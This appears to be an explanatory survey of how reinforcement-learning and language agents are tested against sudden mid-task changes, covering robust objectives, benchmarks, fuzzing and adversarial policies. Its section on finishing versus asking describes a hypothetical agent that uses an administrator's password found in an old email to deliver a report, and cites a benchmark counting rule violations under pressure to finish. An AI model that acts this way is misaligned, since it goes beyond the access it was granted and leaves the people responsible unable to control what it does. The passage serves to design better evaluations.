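*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) follows a small model, Qwen3-4B, through reinforcement learning in simulations of a household, a science laboratory and an online shop. The researchers replaced the agent's task and measured how strongly it kept to actions that suited the old one. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased this persistence in all three environments and reduced the network's attention weight on the wording of the task. The agent may have learned to use its surroundings as a spurious cue. If a kitchen usually comes with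 the same few tasks in training, the agent can succeed without reading the instruction closely.

The researchers also trained agents on altered tasks that called for different actions. These agents were less prone to stick to the old task, and their success rates on unfamiliar tasks were 12.7, 4.4 and 4.1 percentage points higher in the three environments than those of agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. So training by reward doesn't necessarily cause this harm, at least in a model of this size.

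Reinforcement learning may also make results steadier. Over eight runs in *Don't Lose the Thread*, the standard deviation of the average score was 1.9 points for a model trained by reinforcement learning and 3.5 points for one trained only on examples. That test contained no shocks, so it did not measure recovery, but agents with steadier results would need fewer runs in a shock test.

Yang and colleagues trained their models to imitate 2,095 recorded solutions to tasks with added events, so their training results are not evidence about reinforcement learning. A model with 9 billion parameters improved from 26.4% to 28.3% across ToolMaze's four kinds of failure, but it still completed only 2.1% of Gaia2's adaptability scenarios. The training helped somewhat but didn't teach this small model to cope with changes in general.

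### Agents that work without a reset

Most benchmarks give an agent a clean start for every task. An agent that works all week as an office assistant keeps its conversation, notes, files and past mistakes. This persistence is not itself a shock. If the agent renames a file on Monday and can't find it on Thursday, its own action caused the problem, and the rules of the environment haven't changed.

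*No Reset: Evaluating and Training Persistent Agents on Task Sequences* (Froger et al., 2026) studies this setting. According to a news article by Voss (2026), *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, the researchers turned Gaia2 and SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, into series of tasks without resets. Agents that did well on single tasks became less reliable as files and errors accumulated. The researchers then trained agents on whole series of tasks so that they could learn how their earlier actions affect later ones. Voss reports that this sequential reinforcement learning made agents more reliable, including on kinds of task they hadn't trained on.

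The article is only a lead, because it gives no scores for the decline or the improvement and includes an editor's note that figures it attributes to another source still need checking. Chen and colleagues (2026) also describe a similar framework, Connect the Dots, in which an agent alternates between solving a task and updating its notes, and is trained with reinforcement learning over the whole sequence.

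Other comparisons suggest that access to earlier work can help or hurt agents. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), agents that kept their files and notes generally found useful solutions to research tasks earlier than agents that started afresh, though the size of the advantage varied. *SWE-Residual* (2026) gave coding agents a project containing earlier work. In this setting, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 75.4% of the time on tasks from one benchmark that it had completed from a clean start. Chance probably explains part of this, because an agent that succeeded once might also fail on a second clean attempt.

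*LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested a reset by clearing the environment once during long data-analysis tasks. The reset raised accuracy where agents had been doing badly and lowered it where they had been doing well. Clearing a bad state could easily help, but some of this pattern would appear even if the reset had no effect, because the study sorted the tasks by the accuracy of the same runs it then compared with the reset runs. Unusually unlucky runs tend to be followed by better ones, and lucky runs by worse ones.

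A shock test for a persistent agent also has to change the environment. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* does this in 18 environments, where agents handle long streams of requests, such as closing factory orders. The agents keep experience saved before the change, and some of it may be out of date.

### Finishing the task or stopping to ask

Finishing the task after a disruption can be the wrong outcome for an agent that acts on someone's behalf, whereas a robot with a broken leg should usually try to walk again. Suppose an agent writing a report loses access to a shared folder, finds an administrator's password in an old email, and uses it without permission to deliver the report on time. A test that checks only the report would count this as a full recovery and miss the unauthorized access.

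Yang and colleagues handle part of this problem by separating changes to the task from changes to the means of completing it. If the user moves a meeting to 16:00, the checker requires a booking at 16:00. If the meeting room becomes unavailable, the checker still requires the original time, because losing a room doesn't authorise the agent to move the meeting.

A fuller score would also give credit for stopping when the agent needs the user's authorisation. Suppose a tool breaks in each of 100 tasks. In 60 of them another permitted tool can do the job, but in the other 40 only the user can authorise a way forward. Agent A finishes all 100, using someone else's login for the last 40. Agent B finishes 60 and asks the user about the rest. A completes more tasks, but B responds correctly in all 100 and A in only 60. The test needs both kinds of task, because if every task required the user's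 authorisation, an agent that always stopped to ask would get the best score. It should also check what the agent did before it asked, since an agent that asks after using someone else's login has already acted without authorisation.

Gaia2's ambiguity scenarios measure something close to this. They contain impossible or contradictory requests, and the agent should complete the clear parts and report the problem. GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 46.9% of them, although the instructions tell agents to report such problems. The problem is usually present from the start, such as an item that is already out of stock. A tester could turn it into a shock by removing the item from stock just after the agent checks its availability.

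Pressure to finish may affect whether an agent stops. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) counts rule violations in realistic office tasks under two conditions. In one, the agent may stop whenever it chooses. In the other, its instructions urge it not to leave the work unfinished, and the software sends it back to work up to six times if it stops early. Each reminder is labelled as automatic, so the agent has no reason to treat it as the user's permission. The second condition combines several kinds of pressure, so a difference between the two wouldn't show which kind mattered. A tester could still use the design for a shock test by blocking the permitted route under both conditions and counting how often the agent asks, gives up or breaks a rule.

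## How do shock tests relate to other tests of distribution shift?

Shock tests are one of several kinds of tests of distribution shift. These differ mainly in when conditions change and who chooses the change, and an agent can pass one kind and fail another.

| Test | What changes | When | Can the agent adapt? | What testers score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out levels | The layout, under the same rules | Before the episode | Usually not, because its weights are fixed | Return on new levels compared with training levels |
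| Static perturbation | Physics, appearance, sensors or rules | Before the first step | Usually only through memory | Return in each altered world |
| Worst-case adversarial | Whatever an opponent finds most harmful, within limits | Before the episode or at every step | Usually only through memory | The lowest return, or return against the opponent |
| Gradual drift | The rules, in small steps | Throughout | Usually yes | Return over the whole run |
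| Shock | Rules, observations, rewards or other agents | At an unannounced change point | By learning or memory, if it has either | The fall and the recovery, compared with a control run |

The boundaries between these kinds of test aren't strict. For example, an opponent can choose both when a shock happens and what kind of shock it is. The HackAtari variants were static tests, while the key switch in NovGrid was a shock for agents that kept learning.

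### What carries over from supervised learning

In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples, such as photographs of skin marked "harmless" or "cancer". The inputs can change, as when a clinic buys a new camera, or the correct labels can change, as when doctors redefine a diagnosis. For a reinforcement-learning agent, a faulty sensor is like the new camera because it changes the inputs. A key that stops working is more like the new diagnosis, because the same observation now calls for a different action. Some precautions from supervised learning also apply to shock tests, such as testing on data not used in training.

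A classifier's answer doesn't affect which photograph it sees next, so a tester can collect 10,000 photographs from a new camera and give every classifier the same set. An agent's actions do affect what it sees next, so two agents in the same changed world may face different situations. An agent's risk of failure also grows with each step. A classifier that is wrong 1% of the time scores 99%, but an agent with a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step survives 100 steps only 37% of the time.

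In some runs, the agent never encounters the change. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 policies for a simulated robot arm, introducing changes when the gripper first came close to its target. For some policies, about 12% of attempts never reached the change or ended before the policy received a new image. Success rates were 11 to 26 percentage points lower than in control runs with the same actions up to the change point.

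### The robust objective

Many static and adversarial tests come from robust reinforcement learning, which looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst dynamics in a chosen set:

max over π of [ min over P ∈ 𝒫 of J(π, P) ]

Here J is the expected return and 𝒫 is the uncertainty set, which contains every version of the dynamics that the developer wants to allow for. The inner minimum is a policy's lowest expected return across those versions, and the outer maximum selects the policy for which this value is highest. Suppose one policy earns 100 on a dry road and 40 on ice, and another earns 70 and 60. The second scores higher on the robust objective because its worst return is 60 rather than 40, although the first has the higher average.

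The dynamics normally stay fixed for the whole episode. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the theory, first assumes that an adversary chooses them "once and for all" before the agent acts, and treats changing dynamics as an extension. To cover shocks, the minimum has to include sequences:

max over π of [ min over P₁, P₂, … ∈ 𝒫 of J(π, P₁, P₂, …) ]

An adversary that can change the dynamics over time could, for example, switch the road once from dry to icy. The agent's worst case against this adversary is never better than its worst case with fixed dynamics, since the adversary can always repeat the same choice.

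The two versions give the same value under some conditions. In 2005 Garud Iyengar proved this for policies that depend only on the current state, a result that *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) discusses. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as the introduction, adds that the adversary must be able to choose the dynamics separately for every state and action. Such an adversary could make a road slippery only above 80 km/h. A policy that accelerates past that speed would then meet a slippery road even though the dynamics never change, so the fixed worst case already includes this danger.

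If the set contains only an entirely dry road and an entirely icy one, the equivalence can fail. It can also fail for an agent with memory, which may use the first few metres to work out which road it is on and then keep relying on that conclusion after the road has changed. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) notes that most real situations, including its own test tasks, don't allow the adversary to choose separately for every state and action. An agent with a good worst-case score over fixed worlds may therefore still do badly when one world switches to another.

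### Safe on dry road, safe on ice

Imagine a driving policy that can see 100 metres ahead. On a dry road it drives at 90 km/h. On an icy one, its wheels slip as it pulls away, so it stays at 30 km/h. Ignoring reaction time, its braking distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed in metres per second, g is 9.8 and μ is the friction coefficient, here 0.7 for dry road and 0.1 for ice.

| Road | From 30 km/h | From 90 km/h |
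|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5 metres | 46 metres |
| Ice | 35 metres | 319 metres |

The static tests cover only 90 km/h on dry road and 30 km/h on ice, and the policy can stop within 100 metres in both. If ice appears while it is driving at 90 km/h, it needs 319 metres to stop. Even a perfect ice detector wouldn't keep it from hitting an obstacle 100 metres ahead, because it was already driving too fast before the ice appeared. On an empty road it might only need to slow down gently, but it has never driven on ice at that speed and may brake hard and skid.

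A policy can also fail the static test but pass the shock test. A car that starts at the bottom of an icy hill may never climb it because its wheels spin. But if the hill freezes when the car is already close to the top, the car may have enough speed to roll over the crest.

Zhang and colleagues found both patterns in their robot-arm tests. They ran three policies on 1,000 cases each and moved the camera either before the first step or partway through the task. The table gives the percentage of cases each policy completed.

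| Policy | Camera never moves | Moves before the start | Moves during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| π0.5 | 79.5 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5 | 68.8 | 72.6 |

All three did better when the camera moved later, probably because they had already made progress with the familiar view. X-VLA completed 106 cases both when the camera stayed put and when it moved late, but failed the same cases when the new view was there from the start. In 74 of these failures, the arm never came within 18 centimetres of its target, so it never reached the part of the task where the late change would have happened.

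In 84 other cases, a policy succeeded with the old view and with the new view from the start, but failed when the view changed partway through. These cases suggest that the change itself can cause failure, though some may have been close calls that any small difference would have tipped. With the late camera move, HiMem-WAM failed 66 cases that it had completed without a change and completed 67 that it had failed.

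### Do static scores predict shock scores?

If scores on static tests predicted scores on shock tests well, testers could often skip the shock tests, which are more complicated. Nobody seems to have measured how well they do so for standard reinforcement-learning agents. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) pointed out that most work on robust reinforcement learning had changed static attributes, such as an object's mass or position, and this may be one reason for the gap.

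The closest evidence comes from *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which tested 17 robot policies on 22 static changes and 20 changes during the task. The policies' published average scores on the two kinds of change have a correlation of about 0.95. Most of the policies learned mainly from recorded demonstrations, so the results may not carry over to agents that learn from reward.

The policies' ordinary scores, measured with no change, have a correlation of 0.94 with their scores under changes during the task, which is almost as strong as the correlation for static scores. Two weak policies did badly in every condition, which raises both correlations. Without them, the correlations are 0.87 for static scores and 0.79 for ordinary scores, so static tests do seem to add some information. The size of the drop is harder to predict. Static drops and drops during the task correlate at about 0.6, and that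 may be too high because both are measured from the same ordinary score.

A policy's success rate under a change present from the start can be a poor predictor of its success rate when the same kind of change happens during the task. The policy LingBot-VA completed 56.7% of attempts when the target location for an object was changed before the task began, but only 29.2% when it was changed during the task. With camera changes, it completed 6.3% when the change was present from the start and 60.8% when it happened during the task. The earlier and later changes may have differed in strength, so timing may not explain all of the difference.

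*A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) reports a smaller test that did use reinforcement learning. An object was shifted by up to 5 centimetres in each direction, either at the start or in the middle of an episode. Agents that had trained towards a single difficult goal were robust to the early shift but only "somewhat robust" to the later one. The test covered two simulated tasks, which is far too few to estimate how well robustness to one shift predicts robustness to the other. A proper study would apply the same change at the same strength to many agents, both at the start of an episode and at several later moments.

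### What the robustness benchmarks found

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the broadest benchmarks, with more than 60 tasks, mostly in robot control. Its disruptions affect the agent's observations and rewards, its actions, or the environment, which includes the robot's body. All three kinds can be random or adversarial. A tester can choose when a disruption happens and limit it to testing, so the software could run shock tests. But most of the published experiments also include the disruption during training, so the agent can learn to expect it.

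Gu and colleagues added random noise to the observations or actions of a PPO agent on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The agent's return fell quickly as the noise increased, and it fell faster if the noise appeared only in testing. They also used a language model as an adversary, giving it the agent's state and reward and letting it alter the agent's observations. This did more damage than random noise from the same range, and attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500. However, one algorithm for safe control did better with disturbances than without them.

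Another experiment tested OMPO, an algorithm designed for environments whose dynamics change, on a four-legged robot while gravity and wind varied. OMPO performed significantly worse than in undisturbed conditions. Gravity followed a sine wave between 9.81 and 19.62 metres per second squared, averaging 1.5 times Earth's gravity, so some of the drop may come from the heavier load rather than the variation. Because the variation was smooth, the experiment tested drift rather than a sudden shock.

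These experiments don't settle whether methods designed for robustness are better than ordinary ones. Zouitine and colleagues compared the two more directly in the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite. They trained five algorithms on five simulated robots, with ten seeds each, then tested them with a range of fixed body masses and, for some robots, friction levels. They scaled the scores so that TD3, a standard algorithm, gets 0 and M2TD3, a robust version of it, gets 1.

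| Method | What it trains on | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | The normal robot | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | Random masses and friction in each episode | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | Masses and friction chosen by an adversary | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | Pushes from an adversary | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | Actions partly controlled by an adversary | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 and domain randomisation beat TD3 on both measures, RARL beat it only in the worst case, and NR-MDP did worse than TD3 on both. Results varied widely between seeds. M2TD3 and domain randomisation were trained on the same range of conditions that the test used, so their scores show robustness to changes the developer expected.

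Earlier results were less favourable to robust methods. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) compared the standard algorithms PPO and SAC with RARL and RAP, a version of RARL with several adversaries, in the safe-control-gym software. The main task was to balance a pole on a cart. None of the four was consistently the most robust, and the two robust methods had no overall advantage. Training with added noise rarely helped either.

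One of these disturbances was close to a shock. A constant error or force began two steps into an episode of up to 250 steps and continued until the episode ended. Even a small one reduced performance much more than random noise did. A version that lasted only two steps did just as much damage when it affected the pole or the agent's actions, because the pole fell before the disturbance ended. A two-step disturbance to the observations had little effect. The scores probably understate the damage from early falls, because Glossop and colleagues divided each return by the number of steps the episode lasted.

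The newest comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 altered conditions, with five training seeds and fixed weights. On a scale set by two reference returns for each task, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the strongest. Both groups' average scores fell as the changes became stronger. Robust methods probably help overall, but their advantage shrinks as conditions get worse.

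The kind of change a method was designed for didn't reliably predict where it would do best. ATLA-SA, which trains agents against false observations, also scored highest when testers altered the agent's actions. When Chen and colleagues combined several changes, the strongest online and offline methods both fell to less than half their normal scores. In a hopping-robot task, delay alone cut the score by about two-thirds, because the robot falls if it corrects itself too late.

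### One robust policy or one that adapts?

A developer who expects conditions to change can aim for robustness or for adaptation. For the car, the robust choice is never to drive so fast that sudden ice would be fatal. With 100 metres of visibility, the limit is

v = √(2μgd) = √(2 × 0.1 × 9.8 × 100) = 14 metres per second

or about 50 km/h. The policy doesn't need to detect the ice in advance or practise after it appears, but it also has to drive at 50 km/h on every dry day.

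Robots can have the same problem. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained on widely varying dynamics may be overcautious even on the normal robot, and that this training guarantees nothing outside the range it covers. Too much variety in training can also make the policy worse at tasks that need fast, precise movements.

Training for robustness doesn't always reduce normal performance much. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues trained SAC agents against an adversary that slightly altered the states the agents learned from. On three of five simulated robots, the agents coped with a wider range of masses and friction levels, with little loss of performance on the normal robot. The other two showed no clear benefit. The adversary never changed mass or friction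 directly, so robustness can sometimes extend to changes that weren't in the training. However, the test kept each mass and friction level fixed, so it didn't measure how the agents respond to a sudden change.

*HyperSim* (2026) tested something closer to a shock. A person abruptly changed the target object's state, for example by moving it, while a robot arm was working. Policies trained with adversarial disturbances succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 25% for a policy trained without them. All the published rates are multiples of 5%, so each may come from only 20 attempts.

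Adaptation is more attractive when no single behaviour suits all conditions, as with the robots whose motors reversed. *World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation* (2025) compared an adaptive controller with policies trained on the same kinds of motor fault as the test. The faults still reduced those policies' performance, and the adaptive controller did better. The controller's developers ran the comparison themselves, but training the other policies on such faults made it fairer.

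Developers often keep policies fixed after deployment, partly because trial actions could be unsafe, according to *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025). A policy can adapt with fixed weights, but *TAM* (2026) notes that developers usually have to train it together with its estimate of the current conditions, so they can't just add the estimate to an existing policy.

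*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes a method for walking robots that uses data from the real robot to correct a learned model of how it moves, then retrains the policy inside that model. This avoids trial and error on the real robot during retraining, but it would be too slow to help with a fault that makes the robot fall within a second.

Whether a robust or an adaptive policy earns more depends on how often shocks happen, as well as on how well each policy works. Suppose a robust policy gives up 5 points in every episode to be prepared, while an adaptive policy loses 1,000 points in total each time it recovers from a shock. The adaptive policy earns more if shocks are on average more than 1,000 / 5 = 200 episodes apart. This calculation applies only if the agent survives long enough to recover.

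Developers can also combine the two approaches. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) trained a policy with memory under randomised physics, then changed the physics or disabled a random joint partway through a run, so the policy had to revise what it had inferred about the hand. In the car example, a combined policy would drive slowly enough to survive the first seconds on ice and use those seconds to learn how the car now handles.

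## Can planned tests say anything about shocks nobody foresaw?

A planned test can include only shocks that somebody imagined, just as a developer can make a car drive slowly enough for ice only after thinking of ice. In *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026), 21 agents each faced eight changes, including stronger gravity, a push to the robot's body, and noise in its sensors or motors. Each change began at episode 15 of 50. The paper calls the space of possible changes "effectively unbounded", so even a longer list of tests would leave out most of them.

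A list of planned tests covers more events than it names, because an agent encounters only an event's effects. A robot's knee sensor may stick because of frost, a loose wire or a software fault that nobody has heard of, but the robot gets the same stuck reading each time, so one test with that reading covers all three causes. The list still misses events with new effects and untested combinations of familiar effects.

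Publishing the list creates another problem, because agents can become overfitted to it, as Blüml and colleagues warned about their Atari variants.

### The case for extreme tests

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) accept that training can't anticipate everything and argue for much harsher tests. They are concerned with black swans, the writer Nassim Taleb's name for rare, severe and unexpected events. One of their examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions, set off a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

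They want benchmarks that push systems to their breaking points, with "wild" shifts that cause large losses rather than "mild" ones. Some of the benchmarks should be hard even for people. A simulation could include random shocks that permanently alter later events, or let a system's own actions feed back into its environment. The tester only has to reproduce the structure of such events, not guess the next disaster. For example, a simulated market where falling prices trigger more selling would resemble the Flash Crash no matter what started the fall.

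This argument holds only if experience with some strange situations helps in others, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect but don't test. Extreme tests are also harder to interpret, because if people fail too, it may be unclear whether any policy could have succeeded.

### Disasters in a world that hasn't changed

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, argue that black swans can occur in an unchanging environment, because people may misjudge a disaster that was possible all along. They define a black swan of this kind as an action in a particular state that has a small but nonzero probability, which people treat as zero, and a true reward far worse than people believe.

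Lee and colleagues' main example is the collapse of Lehman Brothers, which declared bankruptcy within 72 hours. They argue that only investors' perception of the bank changed in that time, since the US government's estimate of its capacity to absorb losses stayed at 11.7%. The example is less clear than they suggest, because a bank depends on other people's willingness to lend to it, so a change in their perception also changes its environment. Lee and colleagues also prove that any black swan in a changing world counts as one in an unchanging world over a short enough period, so the distinction depends partly on the timescale.

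Suppose a lock jams for good once in 10,000 episodes. A tester who runs 1,000 ordinary episodes has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The tester could force the jam instead, but wouldn't think to try if they considered it impossible.

Lee and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, misperception causes an error in a policy's estimated value that longer experience can't remove, because people interpret the new data in the same distorted way. The lower limit on this error falls to zero as their perception becomes accurate, so more data helps only if it changes what people believe is possible.

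### Getting better through stress

Jin and Lee (2025), two members of the same group, go further in *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*. They argue that static testing can't be enough because environments and attackers keep changing after a system has passed, and they list "We passed *the* robustness test!" as a warning sign. They want systems to be antifragile, Taleb's word for things that gain from shocks instead of merely surviving them. Developers would repeatedly stress-test systems in simulations or other places where failures are recoverable, and update their model of the world after each discovery. Jin and Lee would keep the usual safeguards as well.

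Their formal argument concerns the robustness gap:

Δ = V(π*) − V(π†)

V is the expected return in the real world, π* is the best policy there, and π† is the policy that looks best in the developer's model of the world. If V† is the return that the model predicts, the argument makes three assumptions:

1. The model judges the truly best policy about right: |V(π*) − V†(π*)| ≤ ε.
2. The model badly misjudges the policy it favours: |V(π†) − V†(π†)| ≥ c.
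3. The favoured policy looks only a little better in the model: V†(π†) − V†(π*) ≤ δ.

If c is larger than δ + ε, then

Δ ≥ c − δ − ε > 0

Suppose a developer's model of the roads contains no ice. It predicts a return of 85 for driving at 90 km/h and a return of 80 for driving at 50 km/h. On real roads, which sometimes freeze, the fast policy earns 40 and the slow one still earns 80. Then c = 45, δ = 5 and ε = 0, so the gap is at least 40.

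The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption. Jin and Lee support that assumption with a theorem that in any world with at least three states and two steps, some distorted model leads to a disastrous choice. The theorem doesn't prove that every developer has such a model, so their conclusion that black swans are inevitable seems too strong.

The number of tests doesn't appear in the bound either, so the result doesn't prove that a finite set of tests must be inadequate. A single test on ice might correct the model, and the bound would then no longer apply. The result does support a narrower warning about tests that come from the same faulty model as the policy, because a million simulated drives without ice would only confirm the predicted return of 85.

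It is logically possible for an agent to pass any finite set of tested changes and fail the next one. A tester can rule this out only by assuming something about how the tested and untested changes are related, or by using a world small enough to test completely. For example, if a grid has keys in six colours and only one colour works at a time, a tester can try all five changes from yellow to another colour.

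It's also unclear how much the word "antifragile" adds. Jin and Lee apply it to any system whose average robustness gap shrinks over time, which would include an ordinary agent gradually learning an unchanging task. The earlier *Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024) uses a stricter definition, which requires dynamic regret to grow more slowly than the amount of change in the environment. If the change doubles, a system that meets this definition loses less than twice as much, but it still doesn't gain from the change. Jin also discusses proofs that no algorithm can guarantee even this when changes are completely unpredictable. Assuming that changes follow some pattern could avoid the problem, but Jin warns that the assumption might exclude the black swans.

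### Searching for the limit of adaptation

Testers don't have to pick every change by hand. Biagiola and Tonella (2022), in *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, describe a program called AlphaTest that looks for the boundary between changes a learning agent can absorb and changes it can't. It varies numerical settings, such as the masses of the cart and the pole in CartPole:

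1. AlphaTest repeatedly doubles or halves each setting until the trained agent, with its weights fixed, does badly. This determines how large the later steps should be.
2. It makes the settings harder in those steps. For each combination, the agent continues learning for up to half of its original training time, in three separate runs. The agent has adapted if most runs come within 20% of its original return.
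3. When the agent fails to adapt, AlphaTest tries values halfway between the failure and an earlier success, and continues halving until a success and a failure lie close together.
4. After finding many such pairs, it estimates the untested combinations from their neighbours and calculates the share that the agent can absorb.

For example, an agent might fail to adapt to a cart mass of 5.5 with a pole mass of 4.0, but adapt when the pole mass is 2.05. If the tester considers these two combinations close enough, the pair marks one point on the boundary. AlphaTest also checks whether agents that adapted can still get within 5% of their earlier return on the original task.

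Biagiola and Tonella tested PPO, SAC and DQN on four classic control tasks. When they varied two settings per task, AlphaTest found more boundary pairs than random search in 11 of 12 comparisons, even though random search tried slightly more combinations. With DQN on MountainCar, AlphaTest found about 50 pairs and random search found 8.

The table shows the percentage of combinations each agent adapted to. The figure in brackets is the percentage of those combinations in which the agent could still do the original task.

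| Task | PPO | SAC | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 29 (95) | 12 (86) | 27 (76) |
| Pendulum | 3.0 (80) | 5.0 (85) | 1.4 (88) |
| MountainCar | 1.0 (55) | 0.2 (82) | 0.4 (80) |
| Acrobot | 1.0 (100) | 0.9 (93) | 0.9 (100) |

PPO adapted to the most changes in three tasks, but on MountainCar it often lost its original skill. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that SAC and DQN forgot less there because they replay old experience. PPO's lead over DQN on CartPole is small compared with the variation between repeats.

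An adaptation score of 1% doesn't mean that an agent would fail after 99% of realistic changes. The tested ranges ran well past the point where the fixed agent first failed, so they included many extreme values. Varying more settings also lowers the score. An agent that copes with half the range of each of four independent settings copes with only a sixteenth of the combinations. On CartPole, PPO's score fell from 29% with two settings to 1.4% with four.

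Searching by halving works best if there is a single boundary between success and failure. A policy that changes its behaviour can create more than one. The driving policy discussed earlier slows down only if its wheels slip as it pulls away. If they don't slip on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the car drives at 90 km/h and needs 106 metres to stop, but it can see only 100 metres ahead. It therefore passes on dry road and on ice but fails in between.

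### Millions of generated tests

In fuzz testing, a technique from software engineering, a program generates huge numbers of inputs in the hope that one will cause a failure. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing methods with random testing. Each method had 12 hours to make an agent fail, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times. The agents controlled a two-legged walker on rough ground, the car in MountainCar, and a self-driving car in a simulated city (CARLA).

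The fuzzers altered the conditions at the start of each episode, such as the walker's terrain or the weather and traffic in CARLA. These were static perturbation tests, but the same kind of search could also choose the timing and strength of a shock.

A failure counted only if a second, independently trained policy completed the same task. This check excludes impossible cases, but it also excludes any weakness that both policies share. The table gives the average number of distinct failures ("crashes" in the study).

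| Method | How it searches | MountainCar | Walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Without guidance | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | Favours cases where a small change strongly affects the reward | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | Looks for failures that involve different behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | Learns what normal cases look like, then generates unusual ones | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
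| CureFuzz | Favours cases that a neural network finds unfamiliar | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | Stops runs early if they resemble previous ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every environment, although its results in CARLA varied widely between repeats. Random testing came second in the two simpler environments, largely because it is fast. It ran about 445,000 test cases in the walker environment, compared with 7,400 for SeqDivFuzz.

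A high number of distinct crashes doesn't necessarily mean many weaknesses, because two crashes count as distinct if they differ in either their starting conditions or the agent's path. When Kang and colleagues grouped the CARLA crashes by behaviour, MDPFuzz's crashes formed only two groups, while G-Model's smaller collection formed about ten.

They also report that the methods shared almost no starting conditions that caused crashes, and conclude that each method explores different weaknesses. If the comparison required exact matches, the lack of overlap is weak evidence for this, because two searches would almost never generate the same 15 numbers for the walker's terrain, even if they had found the same fault.

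The overlap between the kinds of failure found by two independent searches would be more informative. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. If two searches each find 20 kinds of failure and share 18, the same method gives an estimate of 20 × 20 / 18, or about 22 kinds in total. If they share only two, the estimate is 200. The estimate will be too high if the searches tend to cover different areas, and it leaves out failures that neither search could reach.

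Automated search can also produce an opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program to beat KataGo using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, but loses to amateurs. Testing KataGo only against increasingly strong ordinary players would probably have missed this weakness.

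### When developers train on the failures

Kang and colleagues retrained the walker on the crashes from each method, then ran all six methods again. After the walker trained on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 42% fewer crashes, but MDPFuzz found 31% more and random testing found 15% more. A developer who repeated only the QDFuzz test would have reported an improvement and missed these increases.

SeqDivFuzz had found only 85 crashes in this experiment, but training the walker on them reduced the number of crashes that each of the six methods could find, by between 2% and 80%. No other method's crashes reduced all six counts. The retrained walker still failed in 1.6% of a separate set of random cases, the same rate as before, and it had handled most of these cases before retraining.

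*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to defend Go programs: training them on hand-built positions, training them in repeated rounds against new attackers, and changing the network's design. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were versions of the original strategy, so the defences failed even against a kind of attack their designers had foreseen.

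Training on some changes can also help an agent handle changes it wasn't trained on. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language-model agent on tasks with reworded requests, decoy tools and misleading tool descriptions. None of the training tasks included a tool that failed while running. In tests where the first tool call returned an error, such as a timeout, the agent closed about 27% of the performance gap that such errors had caused in a comparable agent trained on unaltered tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it had learned to keep trying. This gives some support to Hendrycks and colleagues' expectation, though most of the gap remained.

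A tester could check directly whether an agent gets better through stress by exposing one copy of it to several shocks, training another copy for the same number of steps without them, and then introducing the same unfamiliar shock to both.

### What a failure or a pass is worth

A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If the task was still possible and the agent reliably succeeds without the change, the failure reveals a real weakness, but not how often that weakness would matter. MDPFuzz made the self-driving car fail in 15% of its CARLA cases, compared with 6.6% for random testing, because it searched for cases that cause failures. Neither figure estimates the failure rate on real roads.

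Knowing why an agent failed can also help predict how it will respond to events nobody planned for. If a test shows that a Pong agent follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, any change that stops the paddle from tracking the ball will probably make the agent play worse, even if nobody tested that change.

Passing a test is evidence only about the changes the tester tried and any others that a justified assumption connects to them. If the tester draws changes at random from a fixed distribution and the agent passes all n tests, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.3% after 1,000 tests. This limit applies only to that distribution, so it does not cover locked joints if the distribution never includes them. A search for failures that finds none gives no such limit, although it may have included much harder cases.

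### Secret and freshly generated changes

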